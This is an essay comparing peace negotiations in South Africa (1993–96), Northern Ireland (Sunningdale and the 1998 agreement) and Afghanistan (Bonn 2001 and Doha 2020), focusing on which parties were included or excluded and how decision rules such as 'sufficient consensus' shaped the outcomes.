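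Decisions required sufficient consensus, which in practice, according to Eloff, meant that the ANC and its allies agreed with the government and its allies. A small party's objection was recorded in the minutes but did not block the decision. The 26 participants had equal delegations, but this did not give small parties the power that equal votes had given the small states at Philadelphia, which used them to win equal representation in the Senate.

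Inkatha tested the sufficient-consensus rule on 15 June 1993. It moved that the Negotiating Council should consider a federal constitution and should not finally fix the election date until it had decided how the constitution would be made. Judge Eloff (1993) records in *Government of the Self Governing Territory of Kwazulu versus M J Mahlangu* that eight delegations voted for the motion, fifteen voted against and three abstained. The chair ruled that the motion lacked sufficient consensus, and the election date stood.

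The KwaZulu government asked the Supreme Court in Pretoria to declare the phrase "sufficient consensus" too vague to guide a chair, and to set aside four rulings, including the one on the election date. The two chairs it sued, M. J. Mahlangu and Pravin Gordhan, replied that the parties were bound only in honour and were free to ignore the consensus or leave. Ngubane, for KwaZulu, called this "a startling perception", since it implied that everyone had wasted months of work and a great deal of public money.

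The court dismissed the case on 9 September. Judge Eloff held that it could review the rulings only if the parties had made a contract they meant to be enforceable, and that they had not. He left open whether the chairs had followed the rules, calling that "at least debatable". In their statement after the hearing (*Report to Negotiating Council on Outcome of the Legal Action*), the chairs urged KwaZulu and Inkatha to come back and described the judgment as "morally binding" on them, even though the chairs had won by arguing that nothing decided at the talks was legally binding. The judgment left a party that was overruled at the talks with no real remedy except to walk out, as Inkatha had already done.

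Northern Ireland's negotiators later adopted the term "sufficient consensus" and defined it numerically, as did the parties that formed South Africa's coalition government in 2024. According to Sunday World, the South African parties required agreement from parties holding 60% of the seats, which meant that the two largest, the ANC and the Democratic Alliance, both had to agree.

### An unelected table, then an elected one

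The Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP) objected to the order of events as much as to the decision rule. It wanted the form of the state settled early and feared that the other parties would leave it until the end. It also wanted the negotiators to write the final constitution themselves. An elected assembly would have an ANC majority, and a party with regional support could hope for more from talks in which every delegation was formally equal.

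Under a deal that Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform* dates to 30 June 1993, the negotiators would write an interim constitution and a set of principles that no later text could contradict. An elected assembly would then write the final constitution. On 2 July the Negotiating Council adopted 26 of what became 34 principles, and Inkatha, the KwaZulu government and the Conservatives walked out. The preamble to the interim text, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* (1993), calls the principles a "solemn pact".

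The bargain protected each side from what it feared most. The National Party and the smaller parties knew before the election which rights and institutions a majority could not remove. The ANC did not have to accept a permanent constitution written by unelected negotiators. To enforce the agreed principles, the parties gave a new Constitutional Court the task of checking the final text against them.

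On 16 November 1993 Mandela, de Klerk, Ramaphosa and the government's chief negotiator, Roelf Meyer, settled the last disputes in what the Constitutional Court Trust's *The Multiparty Negotiating Process (1993)* calls the "six pack deal". They agreed that the cabinet would have no minority veto, the government of national unity would last five years, and voters would use a single ballot paper. The deal also covered the powers of the provinces, certification by the court, and a way out of the deadlock that had defeated CODESA. If the assembly could not reach the normal two-thirds majority, a 60% majority would be enough at a later stage. The parties approved the interim constitution within about a day, with only the PAC and the Afrikaner Volksunie voting against it. In December the old white-dominated parliament passed it by 247 votes to 45.

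Unlike in the earlier negotiations, parties' seats in the Constitutional Assembly depended on their votes. The ANC had 312 of the 490 members, counting senators, fifteen short of a two-thirds majority. The assembly adopted a text in May 1996 with about 86% of its members in favour. In September the Constitutional Court refused to certify it, partly because it gave the provinces less power than the constitutional principles required. The assembly amended the text, the court approved it in December, and it came into force in February 1997.

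Inkatha walked out of the assembly in 1995 and had no part in the text of May 1996. The Independent thought the court's ruling offered the party a face-saving way back. The court had defended provincial power, Inkatha's main cause, even though the party was absent.

### Bringing in the parties that had left

The people outside the talks in 1993 were dangerous. Retired generals were organising the Afrikaner right, and one of them, Tienie Groenewald, warned of a secession backed by an army of 500,000. On 25 June armed right-wingers drove the delegates out of the negotiating chamber. In October the parties absent from the talks, their allies in the homelands and the generals' new movement, the Afrikaner Volksfront, formed the Freedom Alliance. About 14,000 people died in political violence between mid-1990 and the April 1994 election, a large share of them in the conflict between ANC and Inkatha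 supporters.

On 21 February 1994 the remaining negotiators changed the interim constitution to win over the absent parties. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inkatha, Right Reject Deal* lists the concessions. Voters would get separate national and provincial ballots, and the provinces would have more power to raise revenue and design their own institutions. Natal would become KwaZulu/Natal. The constitution would recognise a principle of self-determination, which became the thirty-fourth constitutional principle, and a council could pursue an Afrikaner homeland after the election. The negotiators also reopened the registration of parties until 4 March.

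Mandela and de Klerk had agreed on the single ballot in November as one of their six points, and it lasted three months. A group that had boycotted the talks thus won a concession that the parties taking part had failed to get. The Freedom Alliance rejected the package the next day because it left too much power at the centre and did not guarantee an Afrikaner state. Over the previous weekend, political violence had killed 42 people in Natal, including fifteen young ANC supporters who were about to hold a voter education event.

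The alliance broke up in March. General Constand Viljoen, who had the most credibility among Afrikaner soldiers, registered a new party, the Freedom Front, just before the deadline. A week later the Volksfront tried and failed to rescue the ruler of Bophuthatswana from an uprising, and television cameras filmed a homeland soldier shooting wounded white extremists. Viljoen then committed himself to the election. The concessions gave him something to show his followers, but the failure in Bophuthatswana also made the military alternative look hopeless, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The military leader of Ciskei resigned later in March.

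Inkatha held out for another month. A meeting of Mandela, de Klerk, Buthelezi and the Zulu king on 8 April ended without agreement. On 15 April Washington Okumu, a Kenyan mediator, and two South Africans from business organisations went to see Buthelezi, and on 19 April Buthelezi announced that Inkatha would stand. In return he got constitutional recognition of the Zulu monarchy and a promise of international mediation after the election. On 25 April, two days before the main day of voting, Parliament changed the law to let the party register. The mediation never took place, and Inkatha left the Constitutional Assembly in 1995 for that reason.

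### Broad inclusion or a two-party deal

South Africa is often the first example people give of an inclusive process producing a lasting settlement. The constitution has been in force for nearly thirty years, and the civil war many people feared did not happen. But most of the evidence suggests that agreement on the text depended mainly on two parties, the government and the ANC. They restarted the talks, their agreement amounted to sufficient consensus, and their leaders settled the last six points in private. Eloff calls their relationship a "process alliance". If only those two had held seats in 1993, the interim constitution would probably have looked much the same.

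The ANC and the National Party could write a constitution without Inkatha, but they could not hold a peaceful election in Natal without it. Violence there dropped sharply after Inkatha joined the election, although it did not stop. The interim constitution also gave losing parties a reason to stay in the settlement. Any party with more than 5% of the vote could join the cabinet, so Inkatha, with 10.5%, got ministers. The National Party passed the 20% needed for a deputy president by less than half a percentage point, and de Klerk took the post.

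These forms of inclusion came late, were selective, and had little to do with who took part in the drafting. The Conservative Party never returned to the talks, and it boycotted the election. The settlement survived without it because Viljoen had drawn away much of its potential armed support. The PAC had a seat at the talks, voted no, and won just over 1% of the vote in April 1994. Both cases fit Ghais's finding that including an armed group matters only when many people support it.

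The constitution lasted partly because the ANC kept winning elections and had no reason to replace it. A single case is not enough to separate this cause from the others. The most defensible reading is that a two-party deal produced the text, while the late concessions and shared government made it safer for others to accept.

### The economy, and a new dialogue

Critics on the South African left argue that the settlement transferred political power but not economic power. The record of the talks gives them some support. In 1992 Working Group 2 listed "economic freedom, government intervention and economic systems" among the issues on which it had no agreement. Its steering committee drafted a principle that the state could expropriate property in the public interest but had to pay reasonable compensation. Richards and Phillips note that the working group had not discussed the draft before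 CODESA's second session. None of the seven technical committees of 1993 dealt with the economy. Trade unions and business had no seats of their own, although the ANC was allied with the largest union federation, and a business group, the Consultative Business Movement, supplied the secretariat.

Tambo Foundation's *Oliver's Dream Part III* offers a defence. It argues that the central dispute was over whether the majority or racial groups with protected powers should have the right to choose the economic system. The ANC won, and later governments were free to use that right. The final constitution, written by an elected assembly, allows land reform and includes rights to housing and health care. This defence is persuasive about formal powers but weaker on how free the choice was, because the interim constitution, agreed before the first democratic election, protected existing property, the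 central bank's independence and the jobs of white civil servants.

Discontent over what the settlement had failed to deliver contributed to the ANC losing its majority in 2024. The ANC then invited all parties to share in government, and its secretary-general, Fikile Mbalula, spoke of the need for a national dialogue, Mail & Guardian reported. The Democratic Alliance joined the government but withdrew from the dialogue in June 2025, after Ramaphosa, by then president, dismissed one of its deputy ministers. Days before the first convention that August, several foundations that had helped prepare it also pulled out, including those named after Thabo Mbeki, Desmond Tutu and de Klerk. They objected that the timetable was rushed and that the government had taken control of a process meant for citizens. The ANC had made much the same complaint in 1991, when de Klerk called a peace conference on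 his own authority.

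## Northern Ireland, 1973 and 1998

Unionists in Northern Ireland, most of them Protestant, want it to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists, most of them Catholic, want a united Ireland. The conflict over this question, known as the Troubles, began in the late 1960s and killed about 3,500 people. Two agreements were meant to end it, one made at Sunningdale in England in December 1973 and the other in Belfast on Good Friday 1998. Under both, unionists and nationalists would govern together, and a joint body would link their government with the Irish government in Dublin. Seamus Mallon, a nationalist politician active in both periods, called the 1998 agreement "Sunningdale for slow learners". The government set up after Sunningdale lasted five months, while the 1998 agreement has survived several collapses of the government it created. The two agreements also differed greatly in who negotiated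 them.

### Who was at Sunningdale

The British government abolished Northern Ireland's unionist-dominated parliament in 1972. Its policy paper of March 1973, in the House of Commons Parliamentary Papers, proposed an elected assembly and promised to invite "the leaders of the elected representatives of Northern Ireland opinion" to a conference with the Irish government. Supporters of the plan won 52 of the 78 seats at the June election. But of the unionists elected, 26 opposed the plan and 24 supported it, according to Gordon Gillespie's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike* in History Ireland.

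Three Northern Irish parties joined the British and Irish governments at Sunningdale: the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) led by Brian Faulkner, the nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), and the small cross-community Alliance Party. Melaugh's chronology *The Sunningdale Agreement* records that they had agreed in November to form an executive. Neither the unionists who opposed power-sharing nor the armed groups had seats at the talks. The leaders of those unionists were Ian Paisley of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), William Craig of the Vanguard party and Harry West, a dissident in the UUP. The armed groups were the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule, and the loyalist paramilitaries on the unionist side, chiefly the Ulster Defence Association (UDA) and the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF).

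William Whitelaw, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, discussed Paisley's absence with the Irish foreign minister a week before the conference. According to the Department of the Taoiseach (1973), the Irish prime minister's office, Whitelaw said the promise of invitations was not legally binding. He was worried about violence but intended to stand firm. As a last resort, the Irish side would have let Paisley make a speech and leave.

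On 4 December Paisley met Whitelaw's successor, Francis Pym, and demanded seats for himself, Craig and West. According to the official record, PRONI's *Note of a Meeting Between the Secretary of State and Rev Dr Ian Paisley* (1973), Pym replied that Paisley had consistently opposed the plan, so his taking part would not help to advance it. Paisley warned that without an invitation the opposition would be driven to obstruct and destroy the new Assembly.

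Pym later told the House of Commons that he had invited Paisley and Craig "to put their views to the conference" and that they had declined. Paisley replied that he had asked for membership, not for permission to send a deputation. The exchange, recorded in Hansard (1973), shows that the government offered to consult the two men but refused them seats, so they were excluded. The prime minister, Edward Heath, also used the word "exclusion" in a message quoted in The Irish Times' *Much verbal sparring before leaders met*. But one MP suggested that their parties could have attended the earlier talks that formed the executive, so they had also boycotted part of the process.

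### The strike of May 1974

The conference agreed to create a Council of Ireland, with seven ministers from each side of the border. Under the communiqué in Hansard, the ministers' decisions had to be unanimous, so the Northern Irish members could veto any of them. Many unionists still saw the council as a step towards a united Ireland, and an SDLP assembly member encouraged this view by calling it "the vehicle that would trundle Unionists into a united Ireland". In January 1974 the UUP's governing council rejected the Council of Ireland by 427 votes to 374. Faulkner resigned as party leader but remained head of the executive.

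Another MP had asked Pym in December whether the government would test public opinion on the Council. Pym answered that most people in Northern Ireland supported the proposals. At the British general election of February 1974, unionists opposed to Sunningdale won 51% of the vote in Northern Ireland and eleven of its twelve seats. Unionists who supported it won 13% of the vote.

On 14 May the Assembly voted down a motion condemning power-sharing and the Council of Ireland. The Ulster Workers' Council, a loyalist group with members in the power stations, announced a general strike that evening. Power workers cut the electricity supply, and the UDA set up roadblocks to stop people getting to work. The executive agreed on 22 May to postpone most of the Council of Ireland, but by then the strike had wide unionist support. On 28 May, with the power stations close to shutting down, Faulkner asked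 for talks with the strikers. The British minister, Merlyn Rees, refused, and Faulkner and his unionist colleagues resigned. Rees told the Commons in July that the strikers and paramilitaries together had brought the executive down, according to Hansard (1974).

The excluded unionists and their armed allies wrecked the settlement, but inviting Paisley, Craig and West would probably not have saved it. They opposed power-sharing itself, so the talks would likely have ended without agreement. Gillespie doubts that the settlement could have worked in any case, because even the parties in the executive were barely willing to compromise enough. The government's clearer mistake was to go ahead with a unionist partner whose voters were deserting him.

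### An election to decide who was invited

The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, and the main loyalist groups followed in October. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, wanted a seat in talks, but the British government wanted the IRA to start giving up its weapons first.

The two governments asked an international body, chaired by the former US senator George Mitchell, to look at the problem. The International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996) concluded that the paramilitaries on both sides would not disarm before negotiations, whatever anyone else wanted. It suggested some disarmament during the talks instead, and asked every party to commit itself to six principles:

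1. Using only democratic and peaceful means to resolve political issues.
2. The total disarmament of all paramilitary organisations.
3. Verification of that disarmament by an independent commission.
4. Renouncing force, or the threat of it, as a way to influence the talks, and opposing its use by others.
5. Abiding by any agreement reached, and trying to change it only by peaceful means.
6. Urging an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and taking effective steps to prevent them.

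These became known as the Mitchell Principles. They required a promise that Sinn Féin could make and the governments could enforce, instead of a condition that the IRA would not meet. The other entry condition was electoral. Mitchell's body had said that an election could build confidence if it were broadly acceptable, and the British government decided to hold one. Some people believe this decision contributed to the IRA's return to bombing in February 1996, according to ARK, an online archive on Northern Ireland.

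The UK Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Entry to Negotiations, etc) Act 1996* used an election to determine which parties could be invited to the talks. Each of the 18 constituencies elected five delegates from party lists, and the ten parties with the most votes overall each got two more. The minister then had to invite every party with delegates to send a team, provided it met the conditions on non-violence.

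| Party | Share of vote, May 1996 | Constituency seats | Extra seats | In the talks in April 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUP | 24.2% | 28 | 2 | Yes |
| SDLP | 21.4% | 19 | 2 | Yes |
| DUP | 18.8% | 22 | 2 | No |
| Sinn Féin | 15.5% | 15 | 2 | Yes |
| Alliance | 6.5% | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| UK Unionist Party (UKUP) | 3.7% | 1 | 2 | No |
| Progressive Unionist Party (PUP) | 3.5% | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Ulster Democratic Party (UDP) | 2.2% | 0 | 2 | Yes |
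| Women's Coalition | 1.0% | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Labour | 0.9% | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The constituency seats alone would have admitted six parties, and the extra seats brought in four more. Two of these four, the PUP and the UDP, had links to the UVF and the UDA respectively, which gave the loyalist paramilitaries representatives in the talks. Monica McWilliams, a Catholic academic, and Pearl Sagar, a Protestant social worker, founded the Women's Coalition shortly before the election because the established parties had largely ignored their request to put forward women. The coalition won 7,731 votes, enough to enter the talks.

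Turnout was just over 65%. In a memo the next day, PRONI's *Entry to Negotiations Election* (1996), an official called this "a significant validation" of the decision to hold the election. The small parties also gained from the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland's *Ground Rules for Substantive All-Party Negotiations* (1996), which generally limited every party to three negotiators at a meeting, with three more in support. A party with 1% of the vote could therefore send as many people as one with 24%.

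### Sinn Féin enters and the DUP leaves

Sinn Féin could stand in the election, but the ground rules barred it from the talks until "the unequivocal restoration of the ceasefire". Nine parties therefore opened the negotiations without Sinn Féin in June 1996. The condition was unchanged when the Irish parliament discussed it that October (Oireachtas, 1996).

Tony Blair's new Labour government offered to admit Sinn Féin to the talks within weeks of a new ceasefire. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July 1997, and in September Sinn Féin signed up to the Mitchell Principles and joined the talks. The DUP and the UKUP had already walked out in protest and were boycotting the talks, but the UUP, under its new leader David Trimble, stayed.

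Under the ground rules, a party that "demonstrably dishonoured" its commitment to non-violence would lose its seat. The governments used this rule twice in early 1998. They suspended the UDP for about four weeks after members of the UDA killed several Catholics, and Sinn Féin for a little over two weeks after the police blamed the IRA for two killings. Longer suspensions would have punished the parties more, but might have ended the ceasefires.

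### The decision rule, in numbers

The talks used sufficient consensus, a rule borrowed from South Africa, but with much less left to the chair's judgement. Conciliation Resources (1999) reprints the text. If the parties could not agree unanimously, a proposal passed if the parties supporting it met four tests:

- They had won a majority of all valid votes in the May 1996 election.
- They represented a majority of the unionist community.
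- They represented a majority of the nationalist community.
- They made up a majority of the parties taking part.

The British and Irish governments also had to agree, except on Northern Ireland's internal government. The Quill Project's full text of the rules is headed *Rules of Procedure as Adopted Unanimously 29 July 1996* (1996), and the DUP was still in the talks on that date.

The 1996 results show which parties the rule made indispensable. The table treats the election as a measure of support in each community and counts only parties that won seats. Eight parties remained in the talks after the DUP and UKUP left, but the table still includes those two parties' votes in the unionist total.

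| Test | UUP and SDLP | With the PUP and UDP added | With Alliance added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all votes | 45.5% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Share of unionist votes | 46.2% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Share of nationalist votes | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Number of parties (five needed) | 2 | 4 | 5 |

On these figures the UUP needed at least one of the two loyalist parties, which owed their seats to the extra places, to speak for a majority of unionists. The SDLP could speak for a majority of nationalists without Sinn Féin. In September 1997 a procedural motion passed although Sinn Féin voted against part of it. The Irish Times' *Parties agree finally to talks process after 16 months of wrangling* attributed this to the support of the SDLP and the UUP.

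A seat at the talks did not guarantee much say over the text. According to an account of the final two weeks published by Conciliation Resources and written from a position close to the SDLP, Blair's office faxed its draft on Northern Ireland's internal government only to Trimble and John Hume, the SDLP's leader, on 30 March 1998. Even Mitchell, who was chairing the talks, learned of it from the SDLP. There was no round-table negotiation as such, and some participants were surprised by the complete agreement when they saw it on 10 April.

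The governments had promised from the start to put the result to a referendum, which had not happened with Sunningdale. On 22 May 1998, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved the agreement on a turnout of 81%. In the Republic of Ireland, 94% approved the constitutional changes it required. Catholics in Northern Ireland voted yes almost unanimously, but polls suggested only a slim majority of Protestants did.

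### Why the 1998 agreement held better

Unionist politicians were nearly as divided in 1998 as in 1973. In the Assembly elected in June 1998, the unionist parties that supported the agreement, the UUP and the PUP, had 30 seats, according to CAIN, an archive on the conflict. Unionist opponents had 28, of which the DUP and the UKUP held 25 and independents held three. In 1973 the split had been 24 in favour and 26 against. A large rise in unionist support therefore doesn't explain why the later agreement survived.

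War-weariness is one possible explanation for the difference between 1973 and 1998. The Troubles had lasted about five years by the time of Sunningdale, and 74 people died in the first four months of 1974. In January 1996 Mitchell's body reported nearly a year and a half of ceasefires and hundreds of letters and calls from the public, whose main theme was a wish for lasting peace. Weariness probably made the armed groups readier to negotiate, but it does not explain the timing well. The IRA resumed bombing in 1996 and stopped again in 1997, soon after a new British government offered Sinn Féin a date for entering the talks.

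That timing favours an explanation based on British and Irish policy. The two governments had also learned to work together. *Will the Belfast Agreement go the way of Sunningdale?*, an Irish Times opinion article, calls the 1973 conference the first step towards the cooperation that later settlements needed. In January 1974 a Dublin court held that the Irish government's recognition of Northern Ireland's status was "no more than a statement of policy". Faulkner's supporters responded by demanding the repeal of the Irish constitution's claim to the north. In 1998 Irish voters agreed to replace that claim with an aspiration to unity by consent, so Trimble could show unionists a concession that Faulkner never got.

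Both agreements provided for power-sharing, so the details may explain their different outcomes. In 1974 the executive was a coalition of three parties, and its opponents could attack it only from outside. The 1998 agreement gave ministries to every party with enough Assembly seats. The DUP took two of the ten departments in 1999 but refused to attend executive meetings with Sinn Féin. The agreement also provided for the release of paramilitary prisoners within two years, which gave the armed groups a strong reason to keep their ceasefires.

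The best explanation for why nobody repeated the 1974 strike is probably who had seats at the talks. Paisley again had many votes behind him, but this time the parties close to the UDA and the UVF had helped negotiate the agreement and campaigned for it, so he had lost the allies who ran the roadblocks. This explanation overlaps with the others, because tired paramilitaries were more willing to take seats and the governments had designed an election that gave them seats. Some groups remained outside, including the Real IRA, a splinter group that rejected the agreement. It killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh in August 1998 but had too little support to stop the process.

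### The DUP's entry, and the suspensions

The DUP benefited from boycotting the final negotiations. Many unionists resented sharing power with Sinn Féin before the IRA had disarmed, and in the 2003 Assembly election the DUP won 30 seats to the UUP's 27. The institutions were already suspended, and nobody could restore them without the DUP.

The IRA completed its disarmament in 2005. In October 2006 the British and Irish governments held talks at St Andrews and published the St Andrews Agreement. The agreement required Sinn Féin to support the police and the DUP to share power with Sinn Féin. It also changed how the First Minister and deputy First Minister took office. Under the 1998 rules the Assembly elected them together, so the DUP would have had to vote for a Sinn Féin candidate. Under the new rules the parties entitled to the posts would nominate them. Paisley became First Minister in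 May 2007, with Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, as deputy First Minister. The DUP had obtained real changes, but it was working within the main structure of the 1998 agreement it had rejected.

The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers, and neither can function without the other. Either of the two largest parties can therefore stop the executive by withdrawing, and both have done so.

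| Period without a working executive | Immediate cause |
|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | Dispute over IRA disarmament |
| One day each in August and September 2001 | Britain suspended the institutions to gain time for talks |
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Allegations of an IRA spy ring at the Assembly |
| January 2017 to January 2020 | Sinn Féin withdrew over a failed energy scheme |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | The DUP withdrew over trade rules introduced after Brexit |

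Northern Ireland thus had no working executive for about ten of the 24 years after devolution began in December 1999. When the executive returned in 2024, Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin became the first nationalist First Minister. None of these collapses led to a return to violence on the scale of the 1970s, and parties could bring down the executive by walking out, without a strike or roadblocks.

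## Afghanistan: Bonn in 2001 and Doha in 2020

Two sets of talks on the war in Afghanistan each left out one side, whereas in Northern Ireland the British and Irish governments eventually included parties close to the armed groups. At Bonn in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, Afghans designed a new state without the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled the country and sheltered al-Qaeda. In Doha in 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops, and the government of the new state had no seat at the talks.

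### Nine days at Bonn

Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN's envoy, convened the Bonn talks and invited four existing groups, each of which chose its own delegates. The Northern Alliance, whose forces were mainly Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara, had just taken Kabul with American help. The other three groups consisted largely of exiles. The Rome group supported the former king, Zahir Shah, the Cyprus group had links to Iran, and the Peshawar group consisted mostly of Pashtuns based in Pakistan. Pashtuns are Afghanistan's largest ethnic group and made up most of the Taliban.

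The delegates signed an agreement on 5 December after nine days of talks, according to Scoop's *UN talks in Bonn culminate in accord on Afghan Gvt*. Fields and Ahmed, who studied how the conference was run, describe its objectives as limited and achievable. The delegates had to agree on who would govern for the next six months and how Afghans would choose the governments after that, but they did not have to write a constitution.

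The United Nations' *Agreement on Provisional Arrangements in Afghanistan* (2001) lists 23 Afghan signatories, two of them women. It created an interim administration of 30 people under Hamid Karzai, a Pashtun tribal leader who was still fighting the Taliban in the south. At least five of the signatories are also on the list of ministers. The Northern Alliance received the defence, interior, foreign affairs and intelligence posts, and Brooking (2022) points out in *Why Was a Negotiated Peace Always Out of Reach in Afghanistan?* that all four went to Tajiks from one small valley. The delegates admitted in the preamble that some groups had "not been adequately represented" at the talks, without naming any.

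Brooking, who attended the conference as a British diplomat, found no evidence that anyone there had proposed inviting the Taliban. The fighting was still going on, their leaders were in flight, and it was unclear who could have spoken for them. Pakistan, their former patron, did not argue for them either. Diplomats thought Karzai and the Rome group would represent the Pashtuns well enough. Conciliation Resources' *Lessons from Bonn* puts more weight on the American policy of denying Afghanistan to terrorists, and calls the Taliban's exclusion a key condition of the talks. The two accounts are compatible, because the condition did not have to be enforced if no one challenged it.

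### The offer to surrender

On the day the delegates signed at Bonn, a Taliban delegation met Karzai in southern Afghanistan. It included the movement's defence minister, Mullah Obaidullah, and Tayeb Agha, an aide to its leader, Mullah Omar. The next day Karzai announced that the Taliban would surrender Kandahar, Helmand and Zabul provinces in return for an amnesty. In *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory*, Cohen, Preble and Toft (2023) reconstruct these events and conclude that the United States missed a real chance of peace.

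There is good evidence that the offer was made, but less agreement about its terms and who backed it. Barnett Rubin, who worked with the UN's political team, recalled in Deccan Herald's *Did the war in Afghanistan have to happen?* that the Taliban "had no demands, except amnesty". According to Tayeb Agha, whose account Brooking reports, the Taliban asked for more, including their own nominees as governors of the three provinces. Brooking thinks it is unclear who authorized the offer.

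Omar's position is the weakest part of the case. According to the journalist Bette Dam, whose research Cohen and colleagues use, he pleaded with his commanders to start a guerrilla war. When they refused, he gave Obaidullah authority, promised to support his decisions, and left. The Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan then announced that the group would hand its weapons to tribal elders, not to Karzai, whom Omar regarded as an American lackey.

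Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, rejected the deal. The Americans imprisoned the Taliban's former foreign minister at Bagram air base after he approached Karzai in February 2002. The United States Institute of Peace counts dozens of senior Taliban who offered some form of surrender or reconciliation between 2001 and 2004.

### Would the Taliban have taken a seat?

Brahimi later called the failure to invite the Taliban to Bonn "the original sin", and Brooking notes that many Afghans and foreign officials have come to agree. The head of Kabul's negotiating team in 2020 called the exclusion a "strategic mistake", according to the United States Institute of Peace. A witness before the Canadian parliament gave a different account of Brahimi's view, second-hand and recorded by openparliament.ca. The witness said Brahimi thought Bonn was probably the wrong place to include the Taliban,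 and regretted more that nobody brought them into peace talks from January 2002.

The later date fits the evidence better. An invitation to Bonn would have had to reach the Taliban in November, while Omar still wanted to fight and the movement had not given up Osama bin Laden. The Northern Alliance and the United States would both have objected. The Taliban who approached Karzai in December were mostly asking for safety, which an amnesty could have given them without a seat at Bonn.

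An amnesty might have mattered a great deal. Cohen and colleagues cite estimates that the Taliban had lost nearly half of their 60,000 fighters, which left more than 30,000 men deciding whether to go home. They argue that American raids on former Taliban, and alliances with abusive warlords, drove many of these men back to war. Brooking adds that some senior figures returned peacefully, and a few took government posts. But Pakistan's renewed support for the insurgency and the new government's corruption would have remained problems under any amnesty, so an amnesty seems unlikely to have done more than shrink the insurgency.

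### Two assemblies and a constitution

The Bonn delegates had left the larger decisions to two loya jirgas, national assemblies that draw on an Afghan tradition of consultation. The process mostly kept to the delegates' timetable.

| Step | Deadline set at Bonn | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Interim administration | 22 December 2001 | Took office on time |
| Emergency Loya Jirga | Within six months of that | Met in June 2002 |
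| Constitutional Loya Jirga | Within 18 months of the new transitional government | Opened in December 2003 and adopted a constitution in January 2004 |
| National elections | Within two years of the first assembly | Presidential election in October 2004, parliamentary election in 2005 |

The Emergency Loya Jirga was much more representative than Bonn. More than 1,500 people attended, chosen by communities across the country. The Taliban had no delegation, but some attendees held conservative views close to theirs. Many Pashtuns hoped the assembly would give the former king a role. With support from Iran and the Northern Alliance, the American envoy, Zalmay Khalilzad, persuaded him to announce that he would not be a candidate. Some delegates threatened a boycott, and the assembly then chose Karzai, whom the United States preferred.

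The 2004 constitution gave the president great power. The US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR) later investigated the government's fall for Congress. Its report, *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022), calls Bonn "a victors' conference" and argues that such a strong presidency raised the stakes of every election in a country with deep ethnic and regional divisions. Turnout fell from an estimated 68% in 2004 to just under 10% in 2019. The Taliban rejected the constitution as a product of American bombing. It stayed in force for more than 17 years, but the country was at war for most of that time.

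### How Kabul lost its seat

In February 2018 President Ashraf Ghani offered to negotiate with the Taliban and suggested they could become a political party. The Taliban did not reply, although an estimated 30,000 of their fighters joined a three-day ceasefire that June. They regarded Ghani's government as an American puppet and insisted on talking to Washington first. The United States accepted this condition in the autumn, hoping its own talks would lead to talks among Afghans.

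Khalilzad, again the American envoy, promised that "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", including a ceasefire and a dialogue among Afghans. But he once persuaded Ghani to send a delegation to Abu Dhabi, where it waited for days in a hotel for a Taliban team that never came to meet it. In April 2019 he told European allies that he wanted to press on to a final agreement, but they suggested stopping just short of one so that the Taliban would still have a reason to negotiate with Kabul. The United States did not take this advice, and Khalilzad and Mullah Abdul Ghani Baradar of the Taliban signed the agreement on 29 February 2020.

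The full text is attached to Craft's *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), which the American ambassador sent to the UN Security Council. The United States promised to remove all foreign troops within 14 months, and the Taliban promised not to let anyone use Afghan soil to threaten the United States or its allies. Several provisions depended on the absent government:

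- Up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners, most of them in Afghan government jails, and up to 1,000 from "the other side" were to go free by 10 March.
- Talks between the Taliban and "Afghan sides" were to start the same day.
- A permanent ceasefire was only to be an item on the agenda of those talks.
- The talks were to produce a "new post-settlement Afghan Islamic government".

The Doha agreement never mentions Ghani's government by name, and it could not bind that government, which had not signed it. The prisoner clause also referred to the "approval of all relevant sides". Ghani had not seen the full text beforehand. The day after the signing, he said his government had made no commitment to release prisoners, TOLOnews reported. American officials had issued a separate declaration of support in Kabul on the day of the signing, but they later threatened to withhold aid unless he freed the prisoners.

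### Six months late, then stalled

The prisoners were one of the few things the Afghan government could trade for a ceasefire. Ghani released 1,500 and offered to release another 500 every two weeks while talks continued. At that pace, reaching 5,000 would have taken 14 more weeks. The Taliban refused and insisted on the release of specific men on a list. They also objected that the government's 21-member negotiating team was unrepresentative, and American and UN officials had to explain that one side cannot choose the other's delegates. Ghani gave way on the last 400 prisoners in August, after an assembly he had called approved their release.

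Talks opened in Doha on 12 September 2020, six months late. The government and Taliban teams spent about three months on procedure and reached only a verbal agreement on an agenda. The government put a ceasefire at the top of its list, and the Taliban put it at the bottom. Ghani expected the Taliban to join the existing republic. Fatima Gailani, one of his negotiators, told SIGAR that his circle wasted three months waiting for Joe Biden to cancel the US-Taliban agreement. In March 2021, Ghani rejected a US proposal for a transitional government, which would have ended his term.

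On 14 April Biden announced that American forces would leave by September. The Taliban took about half of Afghanistan's 419 districts over the following months. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and on 15 August Ghani fled and the Taliban entered Kabul.

### Would a seat for Kabul have changed the outcome?

SIGAR identified six causes of the government's collapse:

1. Afghan leaders did not believe the United States would really leave.
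2. The United States excluded their government from its talks with the Taliban.
3. The government insisted on absorbing the Taliban into the republic.
4. The Taliban were unwilling to compromise.
5. Ghani governed through a narrow circle of loyalists.
6. The state was highly centralised, corrupt and short of legitimacy.

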